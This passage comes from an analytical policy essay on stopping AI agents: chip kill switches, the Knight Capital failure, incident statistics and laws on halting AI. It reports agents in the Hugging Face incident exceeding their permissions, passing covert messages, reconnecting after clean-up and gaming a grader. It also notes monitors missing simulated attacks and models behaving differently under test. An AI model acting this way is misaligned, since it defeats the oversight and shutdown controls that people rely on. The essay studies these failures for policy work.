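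The withdrawal was quick and thorough because customers had no copies of the models, but it affected far more people than the order named. This overreach differs from that of cutting the power to a data centre, and better hardware would not have prevented it. Organisations that had built a model into their work would have lost it with almost no warning. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that such a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one.

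No agent was doing harm in this case, so it provides little evidence about stopping one that is. The government acted on what it thought users might get the model to do.

### Off switches inside chips

Withdrawing a service does not stop chips that have been stolen or moved beyond the reach of any authority. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the off switch into the chips themselves. A signal to turn off might never reach a chip that is offline in an unknown location, so Petrie's design is a dead man's switch, which halts the chip unless someone keeps approving its use.

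The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises use.
2. To approve, the authoriser returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number.
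3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs a chip needs new licences to restart it.

The switch is hard to defeat because it has so many blocks. An attacker, who usually needs to find only one weakness, would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

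Petrie is mainly concerned with a well-funded group secretly trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips. The design is less suited to stopping an agent during an incident. Petrie suggests that licences should last long enough, perhaps days, for people to restore a broken connection to the authoriser. If the authoriser refused to renew a licence on Friday, the chip might still be working on Sunday. Shorter licences would stop the chip sooner, but a brief network failure could then halt legitimate work. Refusing a licence to stop a dangerous agent would also stop a hospital's software running on the same chip, although Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or jobs.

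The licensing system would be a target too. An attacker could steal the signing keys and unlock every chip, or destroy all copies of the keys and disable every chip permanently. Petrie therefore proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to approve each licence. Attacks on safety equipment have happened before. *The Law of Stop* describes malware, found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, that was built to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

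None of this would work soon, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer still to replace the ones already in use. Petrie has also proposed a version that uses security hardware already in chips, which would be quicker to introduce but easier for a skilled attacker to defeat. For now, physical control of data centres is the most direct way to control computing power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists other measures for data centres, including taking external measurements that indicate what kind of work the chips are doing, and limiting the connections between chips.

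A dead man's switch would have helped the owner of Wiener's bottle factory only if he had checked his stock before each renewal. Likewise, an authoriser who automatically renews every licence provides no oversight.

### Stopping before anyone finds the fault

In 2012, a trading program at the American firm Knight Capital kept buying and selling shares while staff tried to work out what was wrong with it. The program was ordinary software with no language model, but it had lost a stop condition. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm.

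Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old part of the code, unused since 2003, had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and didn't retest the old code. In the summer of 2012, it installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran the old code, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete.

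In 45 minutes, the program made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse because those servers then began running the old code too.

Knight's staff controlled the servers, and the program did nothing to stop them from disconnecting it. They needed a rule to disconnect first and look for the fault afterwards, but the SEC found that the firm had no procedures for such an incident. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

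People may fail to press a stop button even when it is clearly marked and anyone is allowed to use it. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the emergency button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

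OpenAI has since changed the default for its own agents. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads their written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule would have helped Knight, but Knight lost its $460 million in 45 minutes, and the review could have taken 30 of them. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

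An automatic stop would remove the human delay, but the monitor would still have to detect the problem. Axios also reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks on all ten tries and reliably caught only eight. The attacks were designed for the test, so everyday misbehaviour may be easier to detect.

### Agents halted in one place and running in another

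In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, stopped an intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, which its AI-based monitoring helped detect. Staff closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. When the company published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model ran the agents.

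The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had deliberately reduced some safeguards to test its models' ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the agents remained active after Hugging Face ended the intrusion. From 13 to 19 July, the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert, and linked the runs to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

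An earlier attempt to contain the agents had also failed. They were supposed to work separately, but had found a way to leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI service. Their activity took the service down on 4 July. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant.

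Stopping only some of the agents was less effective because there were so many. According to the independent investigation cited in *The Law of Stop*, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack. After an agent's run ended, the others could still use what it had learned. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

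The incident is better evidence for the weak version of the argument than for the strong one. The agents worked around the clean-up as they worked around other obstacles, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone asking them to stop and being refused. It does describe agents that rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from this group. Like Bostrom's agent that goes on counting its ten paperclips, many agents kept working for days after they had found the right answer by cheating, and they broke into other people's computers to do so. They believed the grading program would also check how they had got the answer, but OpenAI's version made no such check.

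In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that, once it knew which model was mainly responsible, it deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. Hugging Face could protect its own machines, but only OpenAI could deactivate the model. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require a combination of broad interventions and more coordination. By contrast, a company may be able to stop a person from misusing a commercial model by blocking that person's access.

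### Models that anyone can run

OpenAI could withdraw its model because it controlled the *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers for anyone to download. They can stop offering the download but can't switch off the copies people already have.

During the incident, Hugging Face staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial services they tried first blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. An attacker who runs an open-weight model is also free from a provider's control. To stop that attacker, someone would have to find the computers or block what the agents do elsewhere.

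In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher ask how widely AI could spread before a worldwide off switch became impossible. They suggest that one possible danger threshold is a model so capable that the world could no longer build such a switch if the model's weights were public and widely copied. Above that threshold, people would have to decide before release whether to stop, because they couldn't stop afterwards.

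### What a halt leaves behind

A halt doesn't undo what an agent has already done. *The Law of Stop* gives the examples of messages sent, payments made, database entries changed, and instructions that other systems will still carry out. If an agent has scheduled a payment for Monday, stopping the agent on Sunday won't cancel it. Similarly, when Knight's program finally stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of positions it had not meant to take.

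Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. Suppose an agent is changing a traveller's flight and has cancelled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one. If someone halts it then, the traveller has no flight. Halting it before the cancellation or after the purchase would avoid this.

Suddenly halting a chemical plant can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut it down in a planned order. An orderly halt for an AI agent might block new actions, finish or reverse the current one, cancel scheduled tasks and save the records before cutting the power, since a sudden loss of power can corrupt the logs that investigators need. But an orderly halt takes time, and an agent that is doing serious damage may have to be stopped at once, even if that leaves actions unfinished.

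### How often people stop harmful AI

The cases above come from companies with security teams or close attention from regulators. For a broader view, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, studied reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI, in *The Law of Stop*. He used the May 2026 version, which predates both the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the Hugging Face incident. He set aside 80 reports to develop his method, which left 1,400.

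Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident without access to the other's answers, using categories Perez had fixed in advance. The categories covered whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved disagreements by rules he had also set in advance, and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

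In 972 of these cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. In the other 241 cases, the most common stop was a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its own product (76), followed by orders from government agencies (58) and courts (41). Platforms or cloud companies cut off 34 systems. A technical cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

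Perez judged that a stop would have been possible in principle in all 972 cases where none happened. In 340 of them, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, either the technology to stop the system didn't exist, or it existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it. Which of these applied depended heavily on the kind of harm and the kind of system.

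| Incidents where a stop was possible but something was missing | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that don't act on their own | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Systems that act on their own | 5 | 30 |

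Authority to order a stop was missing in 80% of all cases, but in only 14% of those involving systems that act on their own. A new legal power to order a stop would therefore help least with these systems, unless someone also built the means to carry out the order.

The overall 80% is fragile, though. Perez classed deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as cases of missing authority, although he acknowledges that no reliable technology can screen out such content in advance. A reader who gives that limitation more weight would put many cases in the other category. Perez also has no measure of how often the two models would agree on this distinction. They agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only about 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult or high-stakes cases on which the models had agreed,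 he changed five.

The finding that 80% of incidents involved no stop also needs careful interpretation, because the database collects things that went wrong. If an operator notices a faulty agent and shuts it down before it does damage, probably nobody reports it. A missing stop also doesn't usually mean that a system resisted one. Perez classed only two incidents as resistance. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting an unrelated political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

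There is even less evidence about software agents. Of the 30 cases in which a system acted on its own and the technology to stop it was missing, only six involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

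## Why the problem is said to call for regulation

Companies fix most faults in their products without being legally required to. A phone maker improves its batteries because customers who dislike one phone buy another. Anyone who wants a law about stopping AI agents therefore has to defend premise 4, that developers will not reliably supply the missing stop conditions without one. Defenders of the premise point to harm to third parties, competition between developers, safety claims that outsiders can't check, and irreparable damage.

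### Who bears the harm

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to clean up after OpenAI's agents, which were taking a test that Hugging Face had no part in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* draws on that incident to ask governments to require developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. The number of outsiders at risk is growing. *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it. If an agent running part of a power grid fails to stop, people who never bought an AI product could lose their electricity.

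An invented example shows how this can lead a well-informed developer to do without a stop capability. Suppose a dependable one costs $20 million a year and eliminates a 1% annual chance that an agent causes $10 billion of harm. The developer would bear only $500 million of that harm, through lost customers and legal claims.

| Per year | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted | $100 million | $5 million |
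| Cost of the stop capability | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net gain | $80 million | −$15 million |

The developer declines, even though society would gain $80 million a year.

The result depends heavily on the developer's share of the harm, which is 5% here. The developer would pay for the capability without a law if its share were above 20%, or if customers paid at least $15 million a year extra for a stoppable product. If the chance of harm were 0.1%, the capability would avert only $10 million a year in expected harm, and a law requiring it would waste money. Such a law would also waste money if the switch worked less than a fifth of the time. Nobody has reliable estimates of these numbers for real agents.

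Liability could fix the problem without a rule about off switches if courts made the developer pay for all the harm. The developer would then gain the same $80 million as society and would buy the capability. But a company can't pay more than it has. A developer worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so the capability saves it $10 million a year in expectation, which is too little to make it buy the capability. Victims must also prove whose agent harmed them, and Hugging Face at first didn't know whose agent had harmed it.

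Compulsory insurance would deal with the developer's limited assets. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would have to charge about $100 million a year for a system that couldn't be stopped, and far less for one that could, so the developer would save money by spending the $20 million. This works only if the insurer can tell the two systems apart. If it charged the same premium for both, insurance would weaken whatever incentive the developer had.

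### Competition, secrecy and irreversible damage

Competition can deter a developer from adding a stop capability even if the developer would bear much of the harm. Suppose its share of the harm is $3 billion, so the capability saves it $30 million a year and costs $20 million. Adding the capability would leave the developer $10 million better off. But if the capability also makes its product slower, and it loses $15 million in profit to a rival as a result, it ends up $5 million worse off. A law that binds both companies removes the rival's advantage, at least within the countries that enforce it.

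People who run AI companies also make this argument. Quartz reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay that the prize is so large that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Anthropic's safety policy shows this pressure. *The Law of Stop* reports that the policy sets out three scenarios for what competitors are doing, and commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in only two of them. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to deliberately pace automated AI development.

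This evidence concerns delay, which is very expensive. Limiting the number of steps an agent may take costs a developer almost nothing, so competition is a poor explanation for leaving the limit out. The endless loops that Hou and colleagues found in agents' code look like ordinary mistakes. A rule requiring someone to check for them might still help.

Customers can reward developers for making stoppable products only if they can tell which products are stoppable. Perez contrasts companies that use AI with airlines, which don't build their aircraft but have their own engineers, maintenance organisations and flight data, as well as compulsory incident reporting and independent investigators. A company that uses a commercial AI model usually can't inspect it and relies on the developer's account. Perez cites a 2025 review of thirty deployed agents, which found that developers had disclosed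 no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them. This problem supports requiring independent testing and published results more directly than requiring an off switch, because customers who could compare products might choose stoppable ones without such a requirement.

Waiting for an accident and then assigning blame is risky when the damage can't be reversed. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent wouldn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. Israel depends on such plants, and a bloom of bacteria shut down most of its desalination capacity in September 2026. Courts mostly act after harm has happened, and legislatures are slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the walking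 tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

### Stop rules for older machines

For well over a century, governments have regulated how machinery is stopped. Perez describes three older kinds of stop, with examples from escalators, chemical plants and railways. Each shows that a law has to specify more than whether a switch exists.

Anyone can stop an escalator by pressing its emergency button, so the rules concern whether people can find the button and what happens if they misuse it. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its buttons, fearing that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. London instead fines people who use an emergency system without reasonable cause.

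A chemical plant can't safely stop all at once, so American law requires written shutdown procedures and assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators. But the worker who notices a danger may not be authorized to act on it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. European law goes further and requires governments to close a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient. These rules don't help if staff misread the warning. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed a pressure alarm to a familiar drainage problem, and the gas that escaped killed four workers.

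On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, treating the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. On the same principle, British authorities could from 1889 order that passenger trains have brakes that applied themselves if the connection between carriages failed. Petrie's chip licences similarly lapse unless somebody renews them.

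Railway law also covers what happens after a stop. In July 2013, a crew parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec without setting enough hand brakes to hold it. Firefighters fighting a locomotive fire shut down the engine, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian regulators then issued rules on securing unattended trains. Similar rules are needed for securing an AI agent halted halfway through a task.

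Most of these rules came after people had died. Europe's main law on chemical accidents is named after Seveso, the Italian town where a plant released a toxic cloud in 1976, and legislators strengthened the law after later disasters at Bhopal and Toulouse. People who want similar rules for AI are asking governments to act before a comparable disaster, so these precedents are good models for what a rule might contain but weaker support for writing one early.

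### Automated trading

Financial regulators already require controls on software that acts faster than its operators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, makes brokers reject orders that exceed preset limits on credit, price or size. Brokers must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these limits, so that a customer's trading program can't loosen them, though the rule doesn't prescribe a kill switch by name.

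European Union rules that took effect in 2018 use the term "kill functionality". A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses, and must know which algorithm sent each order. It must also review its systems every year.

These rules show that a legislature can require a stop function without solving any deep problem about software, but such a requirement has limits. Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades. The American rule was already in force when Knight Capital made its losses, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it.

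### Where the comparison fails

A capable AI agent might work out how people intend to stop it and act to prevent them, whereas a moving train is hard to stop only because of its momentum, and a chemical reaction only because of its heat and pressure. Perez points out that law has long dealt with people who evade controls but has assumed that machines are inert. Volkswagen's managers and engineers, for example, rigged its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, and prosecutors could charge those people.

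Perez treats the Hugging Face incident as evidence that machines outside the laboratory now refuse requests to stop. That reading goes somewhat too far, since OpenAI mentions no such refusal in its account.

The difference matters most for inspection. A train's brakes work the same whether or not an inspector is on board, so a passed test is good evidence about the next journey. Some AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a certificate for an agent is less informative. Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by testing the controls around the agent, for example by checking that a cancelled credential stops working.

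AI agents also do many kinds of work. Each older set of rules covered one technology in one field, so railway inspectors could spend their careers learning about railways. A regulator of AI agents would need to know what counts as a safe halt in a bank, a hospital and a refinery.

The comparison works well, however, for an agent that merely keeps going. Such an agent is like a train whose driver has fallen asleep, a problem engineers have long known how to handle.

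### Objections to regulating at all

Developers have a commercial reason to fix failures that annoy customers, since few customers will pay for an agent that ignores them, but that reason doesn't extend to harm that falls on everybody else. The developer in the example wanted a controllable product, but only up to a cost of $5 million a year. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that leading companies have voluntarily promised to build kill switches, and some newer models seem to comply more often, as Grok 4.6 did in ShutdownMod. However, Perez found that none of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for halting a model that is already running. A company may still be able to do it, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable 5 within hours, but outsiders have no written commitment to rely on.

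Thorstad's criticism of the evidence suggests a different worry, that resistance to shutdown is too speculative to legislate for. He argues that mistaken ideas about its causes can divert limited technical and regulatory resources from where people need them most. Some of the research Perez cites supports him. In one benchmark of realistic situations, the rate of misbehaviour was about 16% when the motive was avoiding shutdown and 26% when it was saving effort. The more common danger was drift, in which an agent takes a series of steps that each look sensible but lead to a violation. In a separate study, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of such violations, giving an average of 3.7 steps' warning.

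Those findings favour rules about monitoring and run limits, which don't depend on resistance. A common but weaker reply to the objection is that a more capable agent would hide its attempts to gain power, so a shortage of incidents is not reassuring. That may be true, but if many incidents and few incidents both count as reasons to regulate, then the number of incidents isn't evidence for regulation. Support has to come from other evidence, such as experiments that look inside the models.

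A law also can't demand a design that nobody has. When Congress ordered American railroads to fit continuous brakes in 1893, they could buy the air brake George Westinghouse had patented 24 years earlier. No one can yet sell a developer an agent guaranteed to accept shutdown. Perez accepts that law cannot create this capability by declaration, but replies that rules can instead require permissions that limit an agent's actions before anyone needs to stop it, and outside controls that work without its cooperation.

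For example, a law could require an agent that pays invoices to use a credential that expires every hour and covers payments only up to $1,000. The bank would refuse a larger payment whatever the model wrote. These controls have gaps. OpenAI's agents regained internet access after staff had removed exposed credentials, and a rule for commercial services doesn't bind someone running a downloaded model in secret. Tight permissions also make an agent less useful. The reply still answers the objection, because banks and software companies already know how to build such controls.

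Even a switch that works may do harm if people trust it too much. *The Law of Stop* describes legal scholar Ben Green's study of 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people can't do this oversight, but that the policies made the algorithms look legitimate anyway. People lose attention when they watch a system that rarely needs them, and even alert professionals hesitate to intervene. Under the rules, airline pilots must abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

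This is a good argument against a law that requires only a stop button. A better rule would make companies rehearse a stop under realistic conditions and record how long it took and what kept running. It could also require some stops to happen automatically, with a person deciding afterwards whether to restart. Rehearsals would still leave some false confidence, since staff who know a drill is coming will be unusually alert.

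Other critics think the debate gives too much weight to controlling the AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They want many kinds of defence, including making AI pursue the right goals, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case a duty on a few large developers would leave many systems uncovered. They warn against protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

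Resilience would reduce the harm whichever version of the shutdown argument is true. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from a runaway agent, a criminal and an ordinary software fault. But running them by hand helps only if staff can disconnect the agent that controls them, so stop functions are part of resilience as well as an alternative to it. Perez combines duties to keep systems stoppable with backups that don't depend on AI. Kapoor and colleagues have a stronger case against slowing AI development than against a tested off switch, which takes far less money and political effort.

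### Which remedies each version supports

The claim that a system will not stop by itself is enough to justify several modest rules. The case for larger rules usually includes the stronger claim that the system will resist being stopped, but each of these rules also needs further assumptions.

| Measure | What has to be true for it to make sense |
|---|---|
| Tested stop functions | Agents sometimes carry on when they should stop, and people can notice in time |
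| Limits on time, steps and spending | Nobody may be watching when an agent goes wrong |
| Incident reporting | Regulators and other companies can learn from failures they would not otherwise hear about |
| Controls the agent can't change | Some agents work around obstacles, including attempts to stop them |
| Licensing before release | Waiting for a failure is too dangerous, and examiners can recognise an unsafe system |
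| A pause in development | Safeguards will improve during the pause, and rivals will pause too |
| A ban | No available safeguard is good enough, and the danger outweighs the benefits people give up |

Incident reporting would also improve the evidence for the other measures. Mandatory reports of successful stops would show how often off switches work, which the AI Incident Database cannot show.

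According to Thorstad, shutdown resistance entered arguments about catastrophe as a reply to critics who said people could simply turn off a malfunctioning AI. If a faulty system will stop when asked, officials can allow its release and intervene when it fails. Otherwise, they have to act beforehand, by licensing it or by preventing anyone from building it. Hastings-Woodhouse calls for regulation partly on these grounds, without choosing between those measures.

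The size of the possible harm can also justify requiring approval in advance. Airliners don't resist anything, but aviation authorities certify them because a faulty one can kill hundreds of people before anyone corrects it. The authorities can also withdraw approval. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before investigators had established the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020 and required changes to each aircraft before it flew again. A licence for AI agents in dangerous jobs could rest on the weak version and the size of the possible harm. Licensing would still need examiners who can tell a safe agent from one that behaves well only in tests.

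Pauses need more support because stopping a whole industry is so expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A court blocked the order as too broad, and the government issued another with the same effect. *The Law of Stop* cites an estimate of 60,000 lost jobs, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a narrower restraint for AI, with evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checkpoints as capabilities grow. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Perez points out that such proposals govern how fast companies develop new systems but leave open how to stop one already in use.

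As the earlier example shows, the case for a pause depends on how much harm it might prevent. Suppose a year's pause would cost society $50 billion. Pausing would not be worthwhile to prevent a $10 billion accident, even one that was certain to happen. But it would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points. Supporters of a pause usually have harm on that scale or worse in mind, so they can favor one despite a great deal of doubt about whether AI systems will resist shutdown. Thorstad's criticism matters most here, because no existing experiment could distinguish a reduction of 0.05 points from no reduction at all.

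## What laws and bills require about stopping AI

*Stopping authority* is the legal or institutional power to order a halt to a running system. Governments have it over trains, refineries and airliners, but hardly any have it over AI. For *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez searched forty laws, standards and company policies on AI for three kinds of binding rules: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build systems that can be halted. He found such rules in seven. Only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation.

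The test for including these seven laws and bills was broad enough to admit California's AI Transparency Act. Under that act, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered an AI tool so that it can no longer label its output. That customer must stop using the tool, but it keeps running for everyone else. None of the seven fully sets out how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

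### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to let a human overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, but the Act doesn't define "safe state". A designer must decide, for example, whether an agent is in a safe state if it has cancelled a traveller's old ticket but not yet bought the new one.

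Article 26(5) requires a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend use if it has reason to think the system may be a risk even when staff follow the provider's instructions. The deployer must also inform the regulator and either the provider or the distributor. A bank that found its lending system rejecting applicants from one ethnic group would have to stop using it, but other banks could keep using it.

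Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, no regulator will be able to shut down a system itself. A national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling copies already in use. But the authority can give the company up to fifteen working days to comply, and companies have between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident. These deadlines are set in days, while Knight Capital's trading program did its damage in 45 minutes.

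Perez also points out that the duty to provide a stop function can move to a company less able to stop the system. If a firm puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or modifies it substantially, the law treats that firm as the provider. The company that trained the model and still runs it must then cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access, but mainly to help the new provider show that the system meets the rules.

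High-risk status depends on what a system is for, so these duties usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary coding agent. For the general-purpose models that agents run on, Article 93 lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice goes further in one respect by treating the loss of the ability to shut a model down as a risk in its own right. Companies that sign the code promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

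### Emergency powers in Asia

South Korea, Vietnam and China already have laws in force under which officials can order some kind of stop.

| Law | In force since | Who may order a stop | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's informatisation act, Article 60 | 2020 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| South Korea's AI act | January 2026 | The science minister | A finding that a company broke its safety duties |
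| Vietnam's AI law | March 2026 | The responsible state agency | A serious incident |
| China's rules on generative AI | August 2023 | Regulators | A company refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious |
| China's rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Regulators | A company refuses to correct a violation |

Article 60 of the Korean informatisation act looks most like a kill-switch law. An agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an "emergency shutdown", and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the act doesn't require anyone to build the function, and the minister may only recommend that companies adopt it. An agency could therefore order a shutdown on a system that lacks the function. The act also puts no agency in charge, and Perez finds it hard to see how the power could work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI act mentions emergency shutdown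 only to fund research into how to implement it.

Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state agency can itself order a suspension or recall. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the agency can act before an incident if it decides they risk causing serious harm.

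The Chinese rules mainly aim to control information. Regulators can suspend a service that produces illegal content, but the rules don't address an agent that keeps acting. The 2026 rules do require a company that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop its service and store the relevant records, which investigators would need afterwards.

### American law before the kill switch bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Under the bill, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training one of the most expensive models.

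Under the bill, a full shutdown meant stopping training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. The bill did not address copies outside the developer's control. The developer would have had to state in advance when it would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill also extended the shutdown requirement to some operators of large computing clusters.

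In 2025, California enacted a lighter law, SB 53. *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative analysis, noted that, unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. Instead, developers must report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act will require similar reports from January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, but neither gives that authority power to stop the model.

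The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 directed officials to design a scheme under which developers could give the government early access to powerful models. The section on the scheme explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. In September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord recommends controls and audits but has no provision for halting a system.

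In June, the US government used export controls to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, that the order showed that the government had enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

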